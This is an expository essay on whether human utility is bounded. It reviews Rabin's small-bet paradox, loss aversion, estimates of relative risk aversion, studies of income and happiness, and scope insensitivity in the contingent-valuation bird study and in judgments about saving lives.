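Few people have such complete beliefs. Someone who has never considered whether a stranger could pay out 2^100 units of utility may have no probability for it, so their beliefs don't determine whether the average is finite. If they did assign probabilities, they could keep an unbounded utility function only if the chances of enormous outcomes fell faster than the utilities rose.

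## Small bets and large fortunes

Most people turn down a coin flip that would lose them $10 on tails and win them $11 on heads. Economists long explained such refusals by diminishing marginal utility, the idea behind Bernoulli's logarithm: each dollar a person might win is worth a little less to them than each dollar they might lose. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that this explanation has an absurd consequence. If someone refuses the bet at every level of wealth because of diminishing marginal utility, their utility function has a ceiling so low that they would refuse to risk $100 on a coin flip, however much they could win.

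### Rabin's theorem

Let U(w) be the utility of a total wealth of w dollars, and suppose that no dollar adds more utility than the one before it. For a person who refuses the bet at wealth w,

U(w + 11) − U(w) ≤ U(w) − U(w − 10).

The next $11 add no more utility than the last $10 did, so each of the next 11 dollars is worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as each of the last 10. Since dollars never gain value as wealth grows, a dollar at wealth w + 11 is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at w − 10, where w is the person's current wealth. The value of a dollar therefore falls by at least 1/11 over that $21 range. The person would also refuse the bet if they were $21 richer, so it falls by at least 1/11 again over the next $21, and over every $21 after that. Once they are $210 richer, another dollar is worth at most 39% of what it is worth now. Once they are $2,100 richer, it is worth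 less than a ten-thousandth of what it is worth now.

These shrinking values have a finite sum. Counting in units of what a dollar is worth to the person today, all the wealth they could ever gain is worth at most

21 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + …) = 21 × 11 = 231.

Gaining an infinite fortune is therefore worth at most 231 times as much to this person as gaining one extra dollar now. Each dollar they already own is worth at least as much to them as that extra dollar, so losing $231 would hurt at least as much as gaining the fortune would please. They turn down any coin flip that could lose them $231, whatever the prize.

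A more careful calculation lowers the figure to Rabin's $100. If the person's last $10 has utility r, the next $11 adds at most r, the $11 after that at most 10/11 of r, and so on, so no gain can add more than 11r. Losing the first $10 lowers their utility by at least r, and so does losing the second. They would also refuse the bet if they were $20 poorer, so the third $10 is worth at least as much as the $11 just above it, which is worth at least 1.1r. By the same reasoning, the fourth $10 is also worth at least 1.1r, the fifth and sixth at least 1.21r each, and so on. Losing $100 therefore lowers their utility by at least 12.2r, which is more than any gain can make up for.

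Rabin gave several consequences of this kind:

| Coin flip the person refuses | At what wealth | Coin flip they must then refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Lose $10 or gain $11 | Any | Lose $100 or gain any sum |
| Lose $100 or gain $110 | Any | Lose $1,000 or gain any sum |
| Lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | Any | Lose $20,000 or gain any sum |
| Lose $100 or gain $105 | Below $350,000 | From $340,000: lose $4,000 or gain $635,670 |

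The last row shows that the problem doesn't depend on what people would do with unlimited wealth. Above $350,000, it assumes only that extra dollars don't become more valuable to this person, so their utility may have no upper bound. They still turn down a bet with even chances of winning more than $600,000 or losing $4,000.

Real people take bets far less generous than that. According to the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, more than half of American families own shares, directly or through funds and pensions, and anyone who owns shares risks losing thousands of dollars for a limited gain. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused a single coin flip to win $200 or lose $100 but was willing to take a hundred such flips. A hundred flips win $5,000 on average and lose money about once in 2,300 tries, so it was sensible to accept them. But someone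 who maximizes the expected utility of wealth must also refuse the hundred flips if they would refuse a single flip at every level of wealth they could reach during the series.

Ordinary people's reluctance to take small favourable bets must come from something other than the shape of their utility for wealth. If that shape explained it, their utility would have a ceiling only a few hundred dollars above their present wealth, and they would refuse the larger favourable bets that they in fact accept. Their reluctance is therefore no evidence of a ceiling at any higher level of wealth either.

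### Do people refuse at every level of wealth?

Rabin expected readers to find the premise plausible and did not test it. The first half, that people refuse such bets at their present wealth, is well supported. *Resolving Rabin's paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2020) reports that 88% of 77 students in Rotterdam refused a coin flip to lose €10 or gain €11. Being wealthy doesn't seem to remove the reluctance. *Anomalies in expected utility theory* (Collins) describes an experiment by Nicholas Barberis and others in which 71% of a private bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, turned down an even chance to lose $500 or win $550.

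People behave similarly when they buy insurance. In 2010 Justin Sydnor found that American homeowners typically paid about $100 a year to lower their deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves, from $1,000 to $500. Fewer than one in twenty made a claim in a given year, so the extra cover was worth less than $25 on average.

The second half of the premise is about what one person would do at many levels of wealth, which is harder to observe. Bleichrodt and colleagues argue that if people at all levels of wealth refuse the bet, each of them would probably still refuse it after becoming richer. This inference is reasonable for modest changes in wealth, though people who are already rich may differ from people who become rich.

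Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2012), in *Is there a plausible theory for decision under risk?*, tested it more directly. In Calcutta, 40 students chose between a sure sum and a coin flip that would add 90 rupees to it or take 50 away. They did this for six sums between 50 and 5,000 rupees, and each student was paid according to one of their choices. Fifty rupees was about a day's pay for them. Allowing for occasional mistakes, Cox and colleagues estimate that 81–82% of the students preferred the sure sum throughout the range. If those students were maximizing expected utility, with each rupee worth no more than the one before, they would also have to prefer 1,000 rupees for certain to a coin flip between 50 rupees and 32 billion.

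Fewer people showed the pattern with other stakes. In Calcutta, 43–48% of 30 students showed it when the flip added 30 rupees or took away 20. In Magdeburg, 54% of 41 students showed it when they faced sums from €3,000 to €110,000 and a flip that added €110 or took away €100. The Magdeburg researchers could offer such sums only because an arrangement with a casino gave each student a small chance of actually receiving the money. Cox and colleagues tested only six sums in each experiment, and the absurd conclusions assume that the students would have made the same choice at all the sums in between. Even so, the results suggest that Rabin's premise holds for a large share of people over a wide range of sums.

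### Gains and losses instead of wealth

The refusals might come from how people treat chances rather than from the utility of wealth. Suppose a person values money in proportion to its amount but gives the better outcome of a coin flip a weight below one half. They refuse to risk $10 to win $11 whenever that weight is below 10/21, or about 0.476. Psychologists who measure such weights usually find averages below that. This person's refusal has nothing to do with marginal utility, so Rabin's calculation does not apply.

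Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, argue that giving up expected utility avoids the problem less often than it seems to, because they prove results like Rabin's for many theories that give it up. In an earlier version, *Are Universal Preferences Possible?*, they suggest that the mistake may be assuming that people have preferences over their final wealth at all. Bleichrodt and colleagues reply that the proofs make an implausible assumption about how people combine a new bet with the risks they already face.

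Cox and colleagues found a different problem with weighting, which is that weighting alone leads to much the same kind of absurdity as utility alone. In Atlanta they offered people a chance of winning $14, ranging from 10% to 90%. People could instead give up ten percentage points of that chance in return for a 20% chance of $4. By the researchers' estimate, 74% of one group preferred this alternative at every starting chance. If someone valued money in proportion to its amount, and chose this way only because of how they weighted chances, they would have to prefer $1,000 for certain to a coin flip for $98,000 or nothing.

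Rabin guessed that people judge a bet by its possible gains and losses relative to their current wealth (their reference point), and that losses count for more than gains of the same size. Suppose losses count double and each dollar otherwise counts the same. A coin flip to lose $10 or gain $11 then scores 11 − 20 = −9, so the person refuses it however rich they are. But they accept a flip to lose $100 or gain anything over $200. The same double weight on losses explains why they refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, so these refusals don't add up to a steep fall in the value of a dollar over thousands of dollars, and they don't imply that utility is bounded.

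Bleichrodt and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They measured how each student weighted chances, then raised the chance of winning the €11 to a level that should have offset the weighting. Assuming that people weight chances of gains and losses alike, the corrected chance averaged 63%, and 74% of the students still refused the bet. When the researchers let the weighting differ, the corrected chance averaged 52% and refusals stayed at 87%. The students' choices among gains showed no sign of diminishing marginal utility over such small amounts, but losses weighed roughly twice as much as gains.

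The most direct test changed only the description of the choice. In one version, the students received some money and then chose whether to take a gamble in which they would lose €10 or win €11. In the other, they chose between €10 for certain and a gamble on €21 or nothing. The odds were the same in both versions, and the researchers adjusted the initial payment so that the possible final amounts were the same too. In the version with a loss, 78% declined the gamble, compared with 62% in the version without one.

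Someone who cared only about final wealth would choose the same way both times, so the difference is evidence against all theories in which only final wealth matters. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that aversion to losses is the only cause of Rabin's paradox. That seems too strong, since most students still chose the safe option when they could lose nothing. The researchers acknowledge that some of them may have treated the sure €10 as already theirs, but the experiment can't show how many.

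Some economists have tried to save expected utility with the same idea. James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj argued in 2006 that the axioms don't determine what the outcomes are. If the outcomes are amounts of income rather than total wealth, a person can refuse small bets at every level of wealth without contradiction. Schechter's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2006) tested the proposal by combining survey data on the incomes of people in rural Paraguay with the choices they made in an experiment. According to Bleichrodt and colleagues, the results are more consistent with people judging a bet by itself than with people adding it to what they own.

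The defence works as a description of behaviour. But someone who judges outcomes as changes from a moving starting point can choose differently between the same two final amounts, depending on whether someone hands them $10 first. Few people would defend that on reflection. If they corrected it, they would take almost any favourable bet of this size, because on any sensible scale for total wealth a $10 loss is too small for the curve of their utility function to matter. Only bets big enough to change how a person lives could then provide evidence about a ceiling on utility.

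### One number for larger stakes

For larger stakes economists usually assume that a person's attitude depends on what fraction of their money is at risk. Someone who would stake a tenth of their wealth on a certain bet at $50,000 would also stake a tenth of it at $5 million. The utility functions with this property have the form

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

where c is wealth or yearly spending and γ (gamma) is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When γ is 1 the formula breaks down and the logarithm takes its place. The coefficient measures how fast money loses its value: if c doubles, the value of another dollar falls to 1/2^γ of what it was. That is a half when γ is 1 and a quarter when γ is 2.

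The function has a ceiling if the coefficient γ is greater than 1, and otherwise has none. With γ = 2 the formula becomes −1/c, which rises towards zero as money grows but drops without limit as money runs out. With γ = 1/2 it becomes 2√c, which starts at zero and has no ceiling. The logarithm, which is the case γ = 1, has neither a ceiling nor a floor. No function in the family is bounded both above and below.

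One way to see what the coefficient means is to ask how much of their money a person would stake on a coin flip if the prize could be as large as they liked:

| Coefficient γ | Ceiling | Floor | Most they would stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | Yes | Everything |
| 1 | No | No | Any share short of everything |
| 1.26 | Yes | No | 93% |
| 2 | Yes | No | 50% |
| 7 | Yes | No | 11% |
| 182 | Yes | No | 0.4% |

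The last row shows Rabin's problem again. If this family describes a person with $1 million who refuses to risk $500 for $550, their coefficient must be about 182, and they would also refuse to risk $4,000 for any gain, however large. The bank clients with $10 million would need a coefficient of about 1,800.

A person with a coefficient of exactly 1 is indifferent between keeping their income and taking a coin flip that would double it or halve it for life. Someone who would refuse the flip has a coefficient above 1, and someone who would take it has a coefficient below 1. If a person's coefficient is the same at every level of wealth, measuring it is enough to tell whether their utility from money has a ceiling, which it does only if the coefficient is above 1.

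It is a strong assumption that a person's coefficient of relative risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth. It is plainly false near zero wealth, since anyone whose coefficient stayed at 1 or more there would refuse every gamble with any chance of leaving them with nothing, whatever the prize. People run small risks of death for ordinary rewards, so destitution can't be infinitely bad for them. At the top, a person's coefficient might be 3 on an ordinary income but fall below 1 if they became a billionaire and stay there, in which case their utility would have no upper bound.

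### Estimates of the number

Thousands of people have answered survey questions much like the double-or-halve question. In 1992 interviewers for the American Health and Retirement Study asked people in their fifties to imagine having a job that guaranteed their current income for life. The interviewers asked whether they would swap it for a job with an even chance of doubling that income or cutting it by a third. They then asked those who said yes about a cut of a half, and those who said no about a cut of a fifth. Robert Barsky and three colleagues reported in 1997 that about two thirds refused even a cut of a fifth, which implies a coefficient of relative risk aversion above 3.76. Only about one in eight would risk a cut of a half.

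If those answers reflect the utility of money, most people's utility has a fairly close upper bound. But the question is hypothetical, and it describes one option as the job a person already has and the other as a gamble that could cost them part of their income. People could therefore refuse the gamble because they are averse to losses, as they do with €10 bets, and the coefficient estimated from their answers would then be too high.

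How much people choose to work is evidence that doesn't involve a gamble. Suppose a person lives off their wages and their hourly wage doubles. If the coefficient is 1, each dollar is worth half as much to them as before, so an hour's pay is worth the same and they have no reason to change their hours. If it is 2, each dollar is worth a quarter as much, so an hour's pay is worth half as much and they should work less. In *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (2006), Raj Chetty turned this reasoning into a formula and applied it to 33 studies of labour supply. The average coefficient was about 1. For it to be above 2, wage rises would have to reduce hours more sharply than any of the studies had found.

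Timo Boppart and Per Krusell documented in 2020 that hours worked in rich countries have fallen over the long run as wages rose. By the same reasoning, this puts the coefficient slightly above 1. But it is weak evidence for so small a difference from 1, because taxes, pensions and the appeal of leisure also changed over that period.

A third method uses spending over time. A person who plans ahead should be unable to gain by moving a dollar of spending from this year to the next, and economists can work out which coefficient makes actual spending and investment returns fit that condition. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 such estimates from 92 studies. They found that researchers report large estimates more readily than small ones, and that economists who choose a coefficient for their models without estimating it choose higher values than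 the estimates support. In a preprint, they put the average after correcting for selective reporting at 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. The finance figures may be high because of the historical returns on shares rather than an upper limit on anyone's utility. Shares have earned far more than safe bonds, and standard models can explain this only if investors are extremely averse to risk.

The methods disagree, and two of the best-known estimates are almost exactly 1, the dividing line. A coefficient of 1.03 implies a ceiling on utility and one of 0.97 doesn't, but no data could tell the two apart, and people with either would make nearly the same choices about any sum that exists. Coefficients of 2 or more would clearly put a ceiling on utility within this family, but the evidence for them comes mainly from hypothetical questions and financial markets, where other explanations are available.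 The estimates support the view that the value of extra money falls at least roughly as fast as the logarithm implies, but give much less support to the view that the total value of money has a limit.

### Income and happiness

Researchers can also ask people how happy they are, instead of inferring the value of money from their choices. In *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2008), Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell used six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005 to estimate how fast the effect of extra income on reported happiness shrinks as income rises. Their six estimates of γ in the formula above ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined estimate of 1.26. They found some evidence that people compress the upper part of the happiness scale, and adjusting for this lowered the combined estimate to 1.24.

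Both figures are above 1, so they imply that utility has a ceiling, but a remote one. With a coefficient of 1.26, raising someone's income from $50,000 a year to $1 million takes them 54% of the way to the ceiling. Raising it to $1 billion a year takes them 92% of the way.

A more famous claim is that happiness stops rising with income altogether, which would be saturation. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day emotional well-being levelled off at a household income of about $75,000, although their overall rating of their lives kept rising. In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth reported that average happiness rose in step with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it. He had used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed Americans at random moments how they felt, and collected about 1.7 million answers.

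Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as the arbiter, and published the result in 2023. They found a plateau only among the unhappiest 15–20% of people, whose happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then barely changed. For most others, happiness kept rising, and for the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000. They attributed the earlier plateau partly to Kahneman and Deaton's questions, which asked whether people had felt certain emotions the day before. Most people gave the happiest possible answers, so the survey could distinguish degrees of unhappiness but couldn't show whether happy people became happier.

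In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth extended the comparison to people with fortunes in the millions or more. They were clearly more satisfied with their lives than people earning over $500,000 a year. The gap between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people on middle and low incomes. This makes it very unlikely that satisfaction levels off at ordinary incomes. It doesn't show that a fortune would make a given person that much happier, because the comparison combines surveys of different groups and satisfied people may be more likely to get rich.

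None of this can establish that happiness rises without limit, because the scales have a top. If each doubling of income adds the same number of points on a scale from 1 to 7, a person reaches 7 at some income, and above that income the pattern has to break down whatever they feel. The step from 5 to 6 may also differ in size from the step from 4 to 5. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in 2019 that stretching some parts of a happiness scale and shrinking others, while keeping the order of the answers, can reverse many well-known findings about which groups are happier on average. The bend in the curve between income and happiness is even more fragile, because it depends entirely on the spacing between answers.

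Even a perfect measure of happiness would not be the utility function that describes people's choices between gambles. People want money for their children or for causes they care about, and may choose a gamble for reasons that never affect how they feel. They may also dislike risks to their happiness. Suppose a person's happiness h is exactly the logarithm of their income, with no ceiling, but they dislike risks to it enough that their choices maximize the average of −e^(−h). Since e^(−h) is 1 divided by their income, they choose between gambles exactly as someone with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 does. They would refuse to stake more than half their income on a coin flip, however much they could win, even though every doubling of their income would make them happier by the same amount.

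## Paying to save birds and people

A second fortune benefits its owner less than the first, but a bird rescued from an oil pond benefits just as much whether it is the first rescued or the 200,000th. Lives therefore seem less likely than money to have diminishing value. Yet when researchers ask people what they would pay to save different numbers of birds or people, the amounts often barely rise with the number. Some writers take this scope insensitivity as evidence that people's utility functions are bounded.

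### The bird study

After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the American authorities could claim damages for harm to wildlife that few people would ever see. The main way to price such harm was contingent valuation, which surveys people on what they would pay to prevent it. Exxon hired the economist William Desvousges and several colleagues, who proposed to test whether the answers change with the amount of harm. Desvousges later recalled expecting the method to pass such a simple test.

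In May and June 1991 the team recruited 1,205 adults in two shopping malls near Atlanta. The participants read that migrating ducks, geese and cranes were dying in uncovered ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States, and that a new regulation would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting. They also read that oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. Each person then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year for the nets. About 400 people were told the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 400 were told 20,000, and the rest were told 200,000.

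| Birds saved each year | Share of the region's migrating waterfowl, as described | Answers used | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | 281 | $88 | $25 |

The researchers had excluded 29% of the answers, mostly because people gave no number, refused on principle to pay, or named an implausibly large sum. Among the remaining answers, they found no significant difference between any two groups. Individual answers varied so much that the survey could easily have missed a rise of $10 or $20, but it would have detected a proportional rise, which would have taken the third group's mean to $8,000.

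The team found the same thing in a second survey, about oil spills. People would pay no more for emergency centres that limited the damage from all spills than for centres that dealt only with spills under 50,000 gallons. In 1993 a government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow cited the bird study and recommended that anyone using such a survey to claim damages first show that the answers vary with the amount of harm.

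### Images, good deeds and attitudes

One explanation is that people picture a single bird with its feathers soaked in oil, whether they are asked about two thousand birds or two hundred thousand, and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, call this valuation by prototype, in which the feeling about a typical member of a set determines the feeling about the whole set, regardless of its size.

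Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch had suggested a different explanation in 1992, that people pay for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. If $25 is enough to make someone feel that they have done their part, they have no reason to offer more for a larger cause. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Scope insensitivity* points out that the two explanations are hard to tell apart by experiment, because both predict a flat response to the number of birds.

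Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade go further and argue that the dollar figures express attitudes rather than prices. People have a feeling of some strength for or against the birds, and they express it on whatever scale the survey offers. In an earlier study, Kahneman and Ritov showed 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum 37 public problems, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon. Some visitors said how much they would pay towards a solution. Others rated the importance of the problem, their political support for acting on it, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. Answers to all four questions put the problems in nearly the same order, with correlations between the rankings of 0.76 to 0.87. Kahneman and colleagues report similar results for punitive damages, where the sums people awarded against companies followed their ratings of how outrageous the companies'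 conduct was.

Answers to the oil-spill survey also suggest that people had no settled price in mind. Only 3% of the respondents who named their own figure named $1,000 a year or more. When the researchers instead asked other respondents whether they would pay $1,000, 34% said yes. If people had known what the protection was worth to them, the two percentages would have been similar.

On any of these accounts, willingness to pay that stays flat as the numbers grow is weak evidence of a bounded utility function. A person might feel equally sorry for 2,000 birds and 200,000, and offer the same $25 to save either group, yet choose the larger group without hesitation if they could save only one.

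### Carson's defence

The economist Richard Carson, who has designed many surveys of this kind, blames the bird study's design. In Carson (1997), *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, he argues that people who fill in a quick questionnaire at a mall may not take in what it offers, and may doubt that a large programme would deliver what it promises. The percentages probably also made the programmes harder to tell apart, because "much less than 1%" and "about 2%" both look small to a reader who skips the raw numbers.

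Carson also reanalysed the critics' data. With the most extreme answers to the bird survey removed, payments rose significantly with the share of birds saved, but people paid only a little over a third more to save a hundred times as many birds. He concedes that anyone who accepts evidence from a quick mall survey should still count the study as evidence of insensitivity. In a repeat of the study by David Schkade and John Payne, 87 people thought aloud as they answered. Their median offers were $25, $30 and $50, and Carson's reanalysis implies that the typical payment roughly doubled for a hundred times as many birds. When a third team asked about American wilderness, people offered $29 on average to protect one large area and $79 to protect all 57 areas, which together covered about ten times as much land.

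Carson counts more than 30 other tests in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good. Two large surveys from 1994, which used face-to-face interviews and extensive visual aids, provided decisive evidence against the idea that people ignore the amount. Carson and Mitchell (1995), in *Sequencing and nesting in contingent valuation surveys*, also reject this idea based on their own test, and describe several design faults that can make people look insensitive to the amount when they are not.

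This is a better reply to the claim that people ignore quantity than to the claim that they give it far too little weight. Carson argues that economic theory predicts only that more of a good thing is worth more, and leaves the size of the increase open. That is true, but the curve is still very flat if people will pay only two or three times as much for ten or a hundred times the quantity. Much of the research has since moved from whether answers rise at all to whether they rise enough, a shift that Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) describe in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*.

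### Do the parts add up to the whole?

An adding-up test can examine the size of the increase without assuming that every bird or lake is worth the same. Suppose one group says what it would pay to clean up a river. A second group hears that the river is already clean and says what it would pay to clean up a lake as well. A third group prices both together. If u is the utility of each situation, then

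u(both) − u(neither) = [u(river) − u(neither)] + [u(both) − u(river)].

This holds for any utility function, however quickly it flattens and whether or not it has a ceiling. As long as the sums are small compared with people's incomes, the first two groups' payments should therefore add up to the third group's. If they don't, either people's answers are inaccurate or no utility function fits their preferences.

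In 2015 Desvousges, with Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train, ran such a test on a package of improvements to rivers and lakes, and the amounts people would pay for the parts did not add up to what they would pay for the whole. The economist John Whitehead disputes the result in *A replication of willingness-to-pay estimates*. He points out that the share of people who agreed to pay did not fall steadily as the price rose, and that many still agreed at the highest price, so the estimated average depends heavily on the statistical method. Under two of three other standard methods, the whole did not differ significantly from the sum of the parts. Desvousges and his co-authors replied in 2020 that the reanalysis contained a dozen mistakes. Whitehead (2024) concedes one mistake, reports that correcting it leaves the conclusions unchanged, and defends most of the other choices as standard practice.

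The exchange doesn't settle the matter, since data this noisy can pass the test simply because the estimates are too imprecise to show a discrepancy. But the test is more relevant to bounded utility than the bird study is, because people with a low ceiling would give flat answers and still pass. People who were only expressing an attitude would tend to fail, because they would offer about the same for the river, the lake and both together.

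### Human lives

In three studies reported in *Insensitivity to the value of human life* (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, 1997), people's judgments about saving human lives depended partly on how many people were at risk. In the first two, people rated a programme that saved a fixed number of lives as more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk. For example, they rated saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 as better than saving 4,500 out of 250,000. In the third study, people said how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a fixed amount of funding. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 for one that threatened 290,000.

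Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call this psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the way a candle visibly brightens a dark room but not a sunlit one. A ceiling on the value of lives saved wouldn't produce this effect, since the number saved is 4,500 in both cases. The effect would make sense if people judged the deaths that remain, and each further death added less to how bad things seemed. But badness could still rise without limit, for example with the logarithm of the number of deaths. In that case, if everyone at risk would otherwise die, saving 4,500 of the 11,000 would be about 29 times as beneficial as saving 4,500 of the 250,000.

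People may also just be responding to the percentage, which is 41% in one case and under 2% in the other. The LessWrong post *The Affect Heuristic* describes an experiment by Paul Slovic and colleagues on support for new airport safety equipment. One group read that the equipment would save 150 lives and rated their support at 10.4 out of 20 on average. Another group read that it would save 98% of 150 lives and averaged 13.6. Since 98% of 150 is 147, people gave more support to saving fewer lives. No utility function that always rises with the number of lives saved would give this result. *Scope insensitivity*, a 2015 review by Dickert and colleagues, likewise suggests that people give more weight to the proportion of victims saved than to the number.

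The numbing effect is less secure than it once seemed. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate the first two studies. The results were mixed overall, and three attempts at the first study found the opposite of numbing, according to *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. If the effect can change direction between samples, it is unlikely to reflect a fixed utility curve.

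Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara argued in 2009 that there is no such curve. In their model, a person judges a death toll by comparing it with others they remember, mostly from the news. Events that kill a few people are far more common than events that kill thousands. Raising a toll from 10 to 110 moves it past many remembered events, but raising it from 10,000 to 10,100 moves it past almost none, so the extra hundred deaths seem to matter much less when the toll is already high. Olivola and Sagara changed people's risky choices about lives by changing which death tolls those people had recently seen. Choices also differed between countries as the model predicts, depending on how often people there encounter disasters with many deaths.

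Taken literally, this model gives every person a bounded scale, because no event can be worse than 100% of the events they remember. But after a year of terrible earthquakes, the same person would judge the same death toll differently, even though they care about people as much as before. The bound comes from how people remember and compare events, so it would be odd to call it a limit on how much they value lives.

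### One number or several

Each person in the bird study saw only one number, so nobody said that 200,000 birds were worth about the same as 2,000. Few people know whether 2,000 is a lot of birds to lose in a year. Kevin Boyle, one of the study's researchers, later pointed out that shoppers, by contrast, can usually compare the alternatives before they decide what each is worth. Vivien Foster and Susana Mourato found more sensitivity to quantity in a survey that let each person choose among several options than in a parallel survey that asked for a single valuation.

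Kahneman and Knetsch's 1992 telephone survey shows how much answers can differ between the two formats. One group said how much they would pay for better environmental services in general, then how much of that sum they would allot to disaster preparedness, and how much of that to rescue equipment and personnel. Their average for the rescue item was $14, compared with $123 in a group asked only about rescue equipment and personnel. Carson replies that economists expect a gap like this, because a good is worth less to people who have already paid for similar ones. That may explain part of the gap, but the second figure is nearly nine times the first.

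Fundraisers who want donors to be more sensitive to numbers can ask them to consider two quantities in a row. In *Unit Asking*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) first asked people how much they would hypothetically give to help one needy person, and then how much they would give to help the whole group. This greatly increased donations for the group, in both real and imagined fundraisers. Hsee and colleagues explain that people who see only one number ignore it, but once they have named an amount for one child, they feel they should offer more for twenty.

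Later results are less encouraging:

- **Data Colada**, a blog about research methods, reports two replications. Both found that the technique raised donations, by about a quarter and a half as much as in the original when measured against the spread of the answers. Separate groups who saw only one number also gave more for 20 children than for one, which the original study had not found.
- **Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues (2023)** asked people to imagine that they were policymakers allocating help to local projects. In the first two of three studies, with 3,442 participants in all, asking about one unit first made people less motivated to help the group.
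- **Maier, Caviola and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating (sequential) unit asking***, led people through a series of growing groups. The technique raised donations once, but the final amount did not keep rising with the size of the group. The paper's subtitle calls the work an unsuccessful quest for scope sensitivity.

Seeing several numbers often makes people more sensitive to them, but it doesn't reliably make their answers proportional. Those answers may not show people's true values either. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed in 2003 that people who start from an arbitrary price give later prices that are consistent with it. A donor who offers $5 for one child and $50 for twenty may be revealing what twenty children are worth to them, or may only be trying to look consistent. But if the same people would give a flat response in one format and a rising one in the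 other, the flatness comes from how the researchers asked and can't be a stable feature of what people want.

### From flat answers to a ceiling

On LessWrong, Kaj Sotala proposed ignoring very small probabilities, and preferred this to bounded utility partly because we want the value of lives to rise in proportion to their number. A commenter replied that nobody in real life acts as if it rises that way, which is why we talk about scope insensitivity, and concluded that people's real utility functions, so far as they have any, are bounded.

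The argument has several gaps. One is that income limits what people can pay, whatever they value. Suppose someone with $50,000 values every bird equally, with no ceiling, and has logarithmic utility for money. If they would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, they would pay about $790 for 20,000 and $7,400 for 200,000. They would pay practically everything they own for 20 million, so they could offer hardly any more for 40 million. Payments that level off therefore don't by themselves show a ceiling on utility, though the income limit can't explain the real answers, which stalled at $88.

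The commenter also infers utility from payments, but utility is defined by choices between gambles, as the commenter insisted elsewhere in the debate. Suppose a person would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. We still don't know whether they would give up the certain rescue of 2,000 for a 2% chance of rescuing 200,000. If they would, saving 200,000 has at least 50 times the utility of saving 2,000 for them, even though they would pay only 10% more. A survey about payments therefore can't settle whether people's utility functions are bounded.

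Even if payments did measure utility, payments that level off wouldn't show that it is bounded, because a curve can flatten without having a ceiling. For example, a function could value 2,000 birds at $80 and add $4 each time the number grows tenfold. It would match the bird study's first and last averages exactly and come within $6 of the middle one. It has no upper limit, but it rises so slowly that a trillion birds would be worth only about $115.

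A bounded function can match the same two averages, but only if its ceiling is implausibly low. If the value of saving n birds is proportional to n/(n + k), as in the earlier example about lives, then k must be about 200 birds and the ceiling about $88. Saving 2,000 birds is then worth 91% of the ceiling. Someone with this utility function would rather save 2,000 birds for certain than take a 90% chance of saving all 8.5 million waterfowl in the region, a choice that hardly anyone who cares about birds would make.

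The commenter had a much higher bound in mind, such as that of someone whose utility is bounded at ten billion lives but who always prefers saving more lives to saving fewer. This person's utility function is almost a straight line at small scales, so the bird answers are just as surprising coming from them as from someone with unbounded utility.

Sotala nevertheless agreed that human utility functions, if people have anything of the kind, are probably bounded, but would not want an AI to share the trait, because it might care less about Sotala and Sotala's family if a billion other people were already doing well. With a function like the one above, where n is the number of people doing well and k is a billion, one more person counts for a quarter as much when a billion others are doing well as when nobody is. Someone who objects to that may still expect people's choices to look bounded,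 without accepting the bound as an account of how much each person matters.

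## Small chances of saving very many people

People's choices between gambles over lives could show whether their utility has a ceiling, but the amounts they would pay to save lives can't. The simplest test is to ask people to choose between saving some lives for certain and a chance of saving more. Someone whose utility levels off should tend to prefer the certain rescue, and more strongly as the numbers grow.

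### Gambles over dozens or hundreds of lives

In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo asked 400 Americans about risky choices involving 50 lives. Half of them read about a ship's captain who finds 50 people stranded on an island in a storm. In one version, the captain can save 45 of them for certain, chosen by lottery, or attempt a rescue with a 90% chance of saving all 50 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. In the other, the captain can save 5 for certain or take a 10% chance of saving all 50. In each version, both options save the same number of people on average. The other half of the participants read about a toxic gas leak with the same numbers. Everyone then said whether the person in the story must take the sure option (which Yeo calls risk-averse), must take the gamble (risk-seeking), or may do either (risk-neutral).

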